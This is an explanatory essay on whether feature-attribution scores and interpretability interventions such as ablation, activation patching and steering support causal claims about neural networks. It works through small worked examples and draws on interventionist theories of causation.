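# From feature attribution to causal claims about what a model computes

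## What attribution scores are and what is concluded from them

Feature attribution methods score each input of a neural network by its share in one output. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph that the network labels "elephant", or the fields of a loan application. The same calculation can score parts inside the network. Engineers use these attribution scores to find bugs, and doctors and auditors use them to judge whether a prediction rests on sensible grounds. In both uses, people tend to take a high score to mean that the input or part caused the network's answer. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on what it measures, which differs among the common methods.

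### The network and its parts

A trained network is a function that combines an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, with a much larger set of numbers, the weights, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate values it computes are called activations, and they change with every input. The network then produces output scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and a last formula turns them into probabilities. An attribution method divides up a single number, written $f(x)$ below, which is usually one logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early study of gradient maps for image classifiers, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits to probabilities because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

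Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into logits, the scores for each possible next token. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole computation as a causal graph, in which every head and every neuron (a single entry in a vector of activations) is a node between input and output. On that view, it makes sense to ask what a part inside the network causes.

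A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can predict a property from them, such as a word's part of speech. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features, each meant to be interpretable, and represents activations using only a few of them at a time. Mueller and colleagues class both tools as correlational because training them changes nothing in the network.

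### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the slope of the output with respect to input $i$ when the other inputs are held fixed. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the size of this slope at each pixel. A common variant, gradient times input, is $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. It comes by analogy with a linear model, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the total.

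Slopes have an obvious weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ back to 0 would take the whole output away. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and adds up the slopes along the straight line from there to the actual input. Let $s_i(\alpha)$ be the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the point $(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x$, which lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line. The score of input $i$ is the average of these slopes times the distance that the input has moved:

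$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line are usually enough.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Switch the features on one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. With $n$ features, $N$ for the full set and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

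$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

A network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so an attribution method needs a rule for handling absent features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, in which $v(S)$ is the average output over data that share the known values, $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Because that average is hard to compute, a common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in the missing values from other data points. A cruder shortcut fills them in from a fixed baseline.

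LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. It minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which features are on in the copy $z$, the kernel $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

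These methods owe much of their standing to uniqueness theorems. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that write the output as a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The terms must add up to the output, missing features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they supply four characterisations of their own. Theorems of this kind establish which formula follows from which requirements, but not whether those requirements are the right ones for a causal question.

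### The same function under each method

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2,3)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, this output comes entirely from the interaction between the two inputs, because setting either one to its baseline value makes the output 0.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
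| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2=3$ and the slope in $x_2$ is 2, which gives the first two rows. The gradient-times-input scores sum to 12, twice the output of 6, because they count the interaction once for each input. For integrated gradients, the point at stage $\alpha$ of the path is $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$, so the score of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3$, and the score of $x_2$ is also 3. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding $x_1$ first contributes 0 and adding it second contributes 6, so its score is 3.

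LIME has no single row because its scores depend on the kernel width, which the user chooses. Suppose all four on/off combinations are included once, there is no complexity penalty, and each switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by $w$. Least squares then gives both inputs a score of $6/(1+w)$. This score is 3, the Shapley value, for a very wide kernel ($w=1$) and approaches 6 as the kernel becomes very narrow.

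Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the function is a product. They disagree for $\min(x_1,x_2)$, whose output at $(2,3)$ is 2. Integrated gradients assigns all of that output to $x_1$, giving $(2,0)$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ along the straight path. Shapley values split it equally, giving $(1,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to distinguish the two methods, and concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

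The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline for the product is $(2,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, only $x_2$ differs from it, and both methods return $(0,6)$, even though the model and the prediction are unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of these methods, works through a similar case and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It sorts the assumptions into five choices: what a missing feature means, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and which quantity to conserve when passing credit backwards through the layers. It also reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

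### From a score to a cause

Papers on feature attribution have used causal wording from the start. Simonyan and colleagues describe the gradient as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most, which is correct for very small changes. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu, and in the caption they refer to the symptoms that "led to the prediction". Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of sentence that they say have appeared in published applied papers, though they do not name the papers: that feature $i$ "caused the prediction", that raising feature $i$ by one unit would change the prediction by $\phi_i$ units, and that feature $i$ matters more than feature $j$ for the underlying phenomenon.

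The product function is enough to refute the sentence about units. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both score $x_2$ at 3, but raising $x_2$ from 3 to 4 raises the output by 2, and setting it to 0 lowers the output by 6, so neither change matches the score. The sentence about the underlying phenomenon is wrong for a different reason. It draws a conclusion about the world from a fact about the model, but a flu model may rely on a symptom that is only correlated with the disease.

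Sarpong and Commey conclude that attribution methods compute associations and not causal effects on the world. That seems right about the world but a little too strong about the model, since some scores consist entirely of real effects of changing the input. The Shapley score of 3 is the average of 0 and 6, which are both real changes in the output when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2, one with $x_2$ absent and one with it present. Averaging loses the information about which change belongs to which situation.

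Their practical proposal is a ten-item reporting checklist. A paper that uses attribution should state:

1. the model and the exact output under study;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display;
3. the baseline;
4. the meaning of feature absence, or the distribution of altered inputs;
5. the path or sampling scheme;
6. which axioms hold;
7. the approximation budget and random seeds;
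8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the weights are random;
9. a measure of faithfulness (how well the scores match what the model does) and one of stability;
10. the known failure modes that apply.

Most of these items make a score reproducible. Only the last three affect whether a reader should believe a conclusion drawn from the score, and how much evidence is needed from them depends on the conclusion.

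### Four conclusions of increasing strength

When a chat model refuses a request, a researcher might draw several conclusions from attribution scores, each a stronger claim than the one before. The first is that changing a certain word in the prompt would have changed the response. The second is that a certain attention head is needed for refusing, or is enough to produce it. The third is that some component carries the concept of harm. The most ambitious is that the model runs a particular algorithm in which it detects harm, checks for an innocent context, and then refuses.

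The claim about changing an input is the weakest, and anyone who can run the model can check it directly. Scores can still mislead about it in both directions. The gradient of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is zero where the function is flat, even though the input matters. SHAP, as originally defined, can give a nonzero score to an input that has no effect on the output. Let $f(x)=x_1$, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$ in all the data, and let both average zero. Either input can then be inferred from the other, so at $(1,1)$ each gets a score of one half, although changing $x_2$ alone doesn't change the output.

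A single attribution score cannot show both whether a part is necessary and whether it is sufficient, which are tested by removing the part and by supplying it alone, respectively. Suppose two switches, both on, control a lamp. In one circuit, the lamp lights only if both switches are on, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In another, it lights if either switch is on, so each is sufficient but not necessary. With "off" as the baseline, each switch has a Shapley value of one half in both circuits. Large networks often resemble the second circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that showing one set of components to be sufficient does not rule out other pathways that would also be sufficient.

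A high attribution score doesn't show which concept a component carries, because the score doesn't measure what the component's activity represents. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. It might have refused because of a concept of toxicity, or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often appears near toxic text, and a component could score highly in either case. Researchers therefore use probes or SAEs to name the concept, but the network may not use what a probe finds. Joshi and colleagues describe an example from BERT, an earlier language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but probes of similar capacity also did well on randomly assigned labels. When researchers removed the part-of-speech information from the activations, BERT's ability to predict words hardly suffered.

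Almost by design, input scores cannot support a claim about which algorithm a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues impose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. But one network could compute $x_1x_2$ by multiplying, and another by computing $\tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big]$. These are different algorithms, and any method that obeys the axiom gives them identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they do not address the interactions between inputs or the network's logic. Scores for internal components do depend on the implementation, so this argument does not apply to them. But a ranking of heads by importance does not specify what each head computes or passes on, and Mueller and colleagues treat an algorithm as essentially a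 complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues compared what each method could establish with what the wording asserted. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was to change activations, measure the effect, and report the discovery of "THE circuit". The study did not count how many findings were false, and its result depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which may be little more than habit in the field.

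## Interventions as the test of a causal claim

Whether a verb like "mediates" overstates a finding depends on what counts as causation. Most researchers who study the inside of networks rely, often without saying so, on the interventionist account, whose current form comes largely from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this account, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second, and most of the work in developing the account is defining "the right way".

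### What counts as an intervention

Under the minimal requirement that Woodward (2018) states in *Explanatory Autonomy*, a variable $X$ causes $Y$ in background circumstances $B$ if and only if at least one intervention that changes the value of $X$ would also change the value of $Y$.

Not every change to $X$ is an intervention. A barometer reading and a storm both depend on air pressure, so the reading usually drops before a storm although it causes nothing. Moving the needle by hand would reveal this, but not if the experimenter first checks the pressure and moves the needle to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock use to exclude such cases. For an intervention $I$ on $X$ with respect to $Y$:

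1. $I$ alone determines the value of $X$, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. Giving patients a drug breaks this condition if they recover only because they expect to.
3. No cause of $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. The experimenter who checks the pressure first breaks this one.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

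Pearl's version uses a system of equations, one for each variable, of the form $X_i=F_i(Pa_i,U_i)$, where $Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for influences outside the model. An intervention, written $do(X_i=x)$, replaces the equation for $X_i$ with $X_i=x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. The conditional probability $P(Y\mid X=x)$ describes the cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$, whereas $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ describes what would happen if someone set $X$ to $x$. For example, observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but setting the barometer to a low reading does not.

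Pearl's account of intervention suits neural networks unusually well. The code is already a list of equations, one per activation, and overwriting an activation in the middle of a run replaces its equation with a fixed value, exactly as Pearl describes. Doctors and economists have to argue at length that their interventions directly changed only their target, but for a single activation this is nearly automatic. The difficulties are in deciding which activations to set and what to call them.

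The size of an effect is the difference between the values $Y$ takes under two settings of $X$, and it depends on the circumstances. For the product $x_1x_2$, lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 6 when $x_1=2$ but doesn't change it when $x_1=0$. Effects along different paths can also cancel. Suppose a unit $c$ copies the input $x$ and the output is $x-c$. Changing $x$ doesn't change the output, so $x$ is not a total cause of it. If the experimenter holds $c$ fixed, however, changing $x$ does change the output, so $x$ is a direct cause. A causal claim about a part of a network therefore needs to specify what happens to the parts downstream of it.

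### Two small networks

Suppose a network has an input $x$ that is 0 or 1, two units $a$ and $b$ that each copy $x$, and an output $y=b$. Since $a$ always equals $y$, a probe on $a$ predicts the output perfectly. If $x$ is 1 half of the time, then $P(y=1\mid a=1)=1$. But $P(y=1\mid do(a=1))=\tfrac12$, the same as with no intervention, so $a$ is not a cause of $y$.

More test data would not expose the mistake, because $a$ matches $y$ for every possible input. The match lacks what Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, calls invariance. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions on its variables. Two effects of a common cause can stay correlated through many kinds of changes, including changes to the common cause itself, and still stop being correlated as soon as someone intervenes on one of them. High accuracy on new prompts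 shows that a correlation is stable, not that it is invariant.

In the second network, the output is $y=\max(a,b)$. The table shows the output of both networks when the input is 1, so $a$ and $b$ start at 1.

| Intervention | $y=b$ | $y=\max(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing $a$ has no effect in either network, because $a$ does nothing in the first, while in the second $a$ and $b$ are each enough to keep the output at 1. Philosophers call the second case overdetermination. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite several studies with a common finding about transformers: researchers switched off many attention heads with little observable effect. They describe such heads as apparently "redundant or superfluous". Removing heads one at a time doesn't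 show whether a head is redundant, like $a$ in the second network, or superfluous, like $a$ in the first.

Intervening on the other unit, $b$, distinguishes the two networks. When $b$ is set to 0, the output of the second network follows $a$, while the output of the first stays at 0 regardless of $a$. When geneticists suspect that one gene complex can stand in for another, they use the same design, inactivating the second and then varying the first. Testing two units this way takes only a few runs, but with 100 components there are about $10^{30}$ sets that a researcher might remove, so testing them all is infeasible. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that research on network internals will therefore systematically miss overdetermined causes.

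The same paper raises a second problem: dependence does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a unit $c$ equals $1+x$, and the output is 1 if $c$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing $x$ changes $c$, and setting $c$ to 0 changes the output. But changing $x$ never changes the output, because $c$ is 1 or 2 on every input. Someone who tested the two links separately and drew an arrow for each would get a path from $x$ to the output, even though $x$ has no effect on it.

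### Which event was the actual cause

Woodward's minimal requirement concerns variables in general, but people often want to know whether a particular activation caused a particular output. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) offers a definition for such cases. The event $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome must have occurred. Second, there must be some way of setting other variables, possibly contrary to fact, such that changing $X$ would have removed the outcome, but keeping $X$ at its actual value would not. Third, the cause must contain no superfluous parts.

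One of their examples has the same structure as the second network. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. By symmetry, so is the second. In the same way, $a=1$ is an actual cause of $\max(a,b)=1$. Setting $b$ to 0 while $a$ remains 1 leaves the output at 1, and then changing $a$ to 0 changes the output to 0.

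The first network shows why the definition needs both halves. Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 removes the output there too. But setting $b$ to 0 removes it even while $a$ is 1, so $a$ fails the second half and the definition correctly excludes it.

Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause of the fire, both when either match suffices and when the fire needs both. Removing one match prevents the fire only in the second case. A stricter definition counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that definition, neither match is a cause when either suffices, and only "at least one match" is. Halpern and Pearl say they have no strong intuition about how best to treat such disjunctions. For a network, a report of which removals change the output is more informative than the word "cause", because readers who disagree about the definition can still use the report.

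In a related arrangement, $b$ is a backup that stays at 0 while $a$ is active and switches on only when $a$ is removed. Removing $a$ alone again leaves the output unchanged. The right experiment here is to remove $a$ while holding $b$ at its actual value of 0, which lowers the output. Language models contain components that behave roughly like this, a phenomenon known as self-repair.

### Circularity and the choice of variables

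The oldest objection to the account is that it is circular, because it defines an intervention in causal terms. Interventionists reply that the four conditions refer to other causal relations, such as whether $I$ reaches $Y$ by another route, and never to whether $X$ causes $Y$. An experimenter can thus use some causal knowledge to gain more. Pearl's formulation is more vulnerable to the objection, because it requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including any that leads from $X$ to $Y$. The interventionists' reply means that the account cannot define causation for someone who has no causal concepts, and its defenders accept this.

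The circularity in the interventionist account does little harm for networks, because the code specifies in advance which activations feed into which. The account also still has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with theories that require a cause to transmit energy or something similar to its effect. The interventionist account counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, while those theories do not. By the same reasoning, an attention head that only suppresses another head counts as a cause of whatever the second head would have prevented.

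The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that the interventionist account ties causation to one kind of test, but the account concerns what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry one out. Observational data can support a claim about what would happen if the right background assumptions hold. A probe could therefore in principle be part of the evidence for a causal claim, but not all of it.

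The choice of variables is the harder problem. Halpern and Pearl note that two closely related models of the same situation can imply opposite conclusions about whether one event caused another. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model is better. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) agrees that different variables lead to different causal conclusions and defends several criteria for choosing among them.

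The second network shows how much can depend on the choice of variables. If we replace $a$ and $b$ with their sum $s=a+b$ and their difference $d=a-b$, the output becomes $(s+|d|)/2$, which is the same function as before. At $a=b=1$ the new variables are $s=2$ and $d=0$. Setting $s$ to 0 and leaving $d$ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. A single intervention now finds the cause, and the overdetermination has disappeared, although the network has not changed. Researchers can describe a transformer's activations in terms of neurons, SAE features or any other set of directions, and each description makes different causes easy to find. The reply that one should argue about which model is better is reasonable, but the researcher still has to show that one model is better than the others.

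### Removing and swapping activations

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation, disabling a neuron or a larger part and observing how the behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner recount that early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Current work usually targets parts with a suspected role.

An activation always has some value, so removing a component means choosing a replacement value. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input, drawn at random. These methods can give different results. Suppose a unit $c$ equals 5 on half of all inputs and 7 on the other half, and the output is $(c-6)^2$, which is therefore always 1. Zero ablation changes the output to 36, mean ablation changes it to 0, and resample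 ablation leaves it at 1.

All three are interventions, and $c$ meets Woodward's minimal requirement for a cause of the output, since setting it to 0 changes the output. But a researcher probably wants to know whether the information that $c$ carries about the input affects the output. That information does not, and only resampling shows this. The replacement value thus plays the same role in ablation as the baseline does in attribution.

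Resampling, too, can put a network in a state that no input produces. In the networks above, setting $a$ to 0 while $b$ stays at 1 does this, even though each value is ordinary by itself. Millière and Buckner require that the change in behaviour fit the hypothesis under test, and that it can't be explained merely by the network having been pushed away from its training data.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one that has a known meaning. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in some respect, such as a harmful request that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers, runs the model on both, and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the model on one prompt, substituting a component's activation from the other run, and measures how the output changes. The patch becomes an interchange intervention if the researcher also makes the corresponding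 swap in a candidate algorithm and compares the results.

Copying an activation from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the component's original value was necessary for refusing. Copying in the other direction tests whether that value is sufficient when the rest of the network is processing the harmless prompt. In the network $y=\max(a,b)$, patching $a$ from the run with $x=0$ into the run with $x=1$ leaves the output at 1, while the reverse patch raises it from 0 to 1, so $a$ is sufficient but not necessary. In the network $y=\min(a,b)$, the output is 0 after either patch, so $a$ is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who patched in only one direction would find $a$ in one of these networks and miss it in the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test both directions.

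The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Woodward discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. The claims that scarlet causes pecking and that red causes pecking are both true, but the second is better because the pigeon also pecks at every other shade of red. Woodward's standard, which he calls proportionality, is that a causal claim should represent as much as possible of how the effect depends on the cause, without asserting dependence where there is none. Claims meet this standard to different degrees, and one that does poorly can still be true. An experimenter who compared only scarlet with cyan would get a correct result but would not know whether the pigeon pecks at crimson or green. Similarly, a researcher who patches between only one harmful and one harmless prompt cannot tell whether the component responds to harm, to the word "bomb", or to the length of the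 request.

### When an edit moves more than one concept

A researcher can easily set an activation, but to set a concept, they have to assume that a certain change to the activations changes that concept and no other.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, describes a medical version of the problem. In a hypothetical trial, patients whose diet keeps their total cholesterol at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high level. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, and very different mixtures can give the same total. "Setting total cholesterol to medium" therefore does not specify a single intervention, and even with perfect randomisation, the 20% reduction reflects whatever mixture the diets produced. Dong proposes asking first whether the effect is well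 defined, and then whether the intervention can identify it. The answer can differ between outcomes, so the same manipulation may be suitable for studying some other aspect of health.

Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, is open to the same doubt. Suppose that in a two-dimensional activation space the direction $u=(1,0)$ represents harm and $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ represents a medical topic. Adding $5u$ raises the activation's component along $u$ by 5, but also raises its component along $w$ by $5\times0.6=3$. If the model's refusals depend only on $w$, the edit will produce more refusals and the researcher will wrongly attribute them to harm. The edit is a valid intervention on the activation vector, but as an intervention on the concept of harm it violates Woodward's second condition, as a placebo effect does, because it affects the output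 by a route that bypasses harm. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions.

Joshi and colleagues argue that successful steering demonstrates a way to control a model but doesn't show that the model represents the concept in question. A steering direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well. They suggest checking whether the direction still has its effect on other kinds of data and whether it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. If sentiment and topic, for example, always change together in the data, no method that learns from those data alone can separate them.

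### How papers word their claims

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder: association (seeing), intervention (doing), and counterfactuals (imagining). "What happens if we double the price?" is a question about intervention, and we cannot answer it from sales records at the current price. In general, answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

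Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to research on model internals, with refusal as their example.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new ways of getting round refusals |
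| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, which change to the activations would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

An automatically written description that predicts when an SAE feature is active is evidence on the lowest rung of this ladder. Finding a circuit by ablation provides evidence on the middle rung. But the claims that papers make using these methods often belong on the top rung, such as that a feature corresponds to a concept or that a circuit is the key mediator of a behaviour.

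Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without an edit, fixing the random seed if the model samples its words, and the edited run is the counterfactual. This is impossible in a drug trial, where a patient cannot both take the drug and not take it. The pessimism is better founded for claims about concepts, because nobody can rerun a prompt with only "harm" changed until they have settled which change to the activations counts as changing "harm".

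Drawing a causal conclusion from evidence requires assumptions that rule out other explanations. Econometricians call these identification assumptions and usually state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for them in papers on model internals. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. For SAEs, one assumption is that the dictionary recovers the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues tested this by training SAEs of different sizes on the same model, and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one.

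Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. None reported a test that could have refuted the causal claim, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, to support the causal claim without separately stating their assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found no section on identification assumptions. In that audit, 19 or 26 papers used validation scores in this way, depending on the rule for settling disagreements between the two coders.

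These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, and Lin and Liu do not present them as estimates of prevalence. They picked the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could not find an assumptions section in the body of a paper and were almost certain to count zero. They also agreed poorly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The ten-paper audit did include searches of the main text, so it is better evidence that the section is missing. But a paper without the section can still discuss some of its assumptions, as the six partial discussions show.

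Lin and Liu draw a proposal from the audits that does not depend on the counts. They propose that a paper state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. A researcher who removed $a$ from the network $y=\max(a,b)$, saw no change and concluded that $a$ was idle would then have to write down the assumption that no other unit supplies the same signal. Removing $b$ instead and finding the output still at 1 would refute that assumption.

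## Shapley values and integrated gradients as predictions of what a change would do

Readers also often assume, without saying so, that attribution scores predict what changing the input would do. They take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical paper that uses Shapley values, explains that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the reading of zero as "no contribution" to 2010 work by Strumbelj and Kononenko, and argues that SHAP scores can mislead about which features are relevant.

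### Wrong signs and misleading zeros

Suppose a model $f$ has a single input, currently $x=1$, and the baseline is 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give that input the score $f(1)-f(0)$, because there are no other inputs to share the difference.

For $f(x)=3x-2x^2$ the score is $1-0=+1$, but raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to $3.3-2.42=0.88$. For $f(x)=x^2-x$ the score is $0-0=0$, but the same change raises the output to $1.21-1.1=0.11$, so the feature does matter.

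The scores are calculated correctly, but they compare $x=1$ with the baseline, whereas the reader wants to compare it with a nearby value. A function can pass through the same two points in many ways. For any number $c$, the function $x+c\,x(1-x)$ is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so its score is always 1, but its slope at $x=1$ is $1-c$, which can be any number. The sign can also be wrong across a wide range of inputs. The score of $3x-2x^2$ is positive for every input between 0 and 1.5, but the function starts falling at 0.75, so the sign is wrong for half of that range.

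Even in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value can have the opposite sign from the effect of increasing that feature. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_j$ its average value. Suppose a higher income lowers the predicted risk of default. An applicant with a below-average income then gets a positive Shapley value for income, because the predicted risk is higher than it would be with an average income, but raising the applicant's income would lower the predicted risk.

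When the baseline is a population, the sign of a feature's Shapley value can also depend on the other people in it. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) takes the model $g=x_1-x_2^2$ and a person at $(16,4)$, and treats the two features as independent. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is then the population average of $x_2^2$ minus 16. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the Shapley value is $-3$. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is $+12$. In both populations, the model's slope in $x_2$ at this person's values is $-8$, and moving their $x_2$ from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 0 to $-9$.

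### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that no way of interpreting the scores can remove the problem in general. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear (when two models are added together, their scores add too). SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

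The theorem treats the reading of a score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the attribution, and applies some rule to it, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is its chance of answering "lowers" when that is true. Both are worst cases: each is the lowest chance over all the models in the class for which the answer in question is correct. Under the theorem's assumptions, every rule satisfies

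$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A user who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1.

The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which neural networks easily provide. The question must also be local, about the model's behaviour near $x$, so that the model can vary elsewhere, including at the baseline. One can then take a model that rises near $x$ and another that falls there, and adjust both elsewhere until their baseline outputs give the same score. Linearity lets the argument handle one feature at a time.

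The functions $x$ and $3x-2x^2$ are such a pair. Both score $+1$ at $x=1$, where the first is increasing and the second is decreasing. A rule that answers "raises" with probability $p$ when the score is $+1$ is right about $x$ with probability $p$ and about $3x-2x^2$ with probability $1-p$. Its worst-case probabilities of being right about increasing functions and about decreasing functions therefore sum to at most 1.

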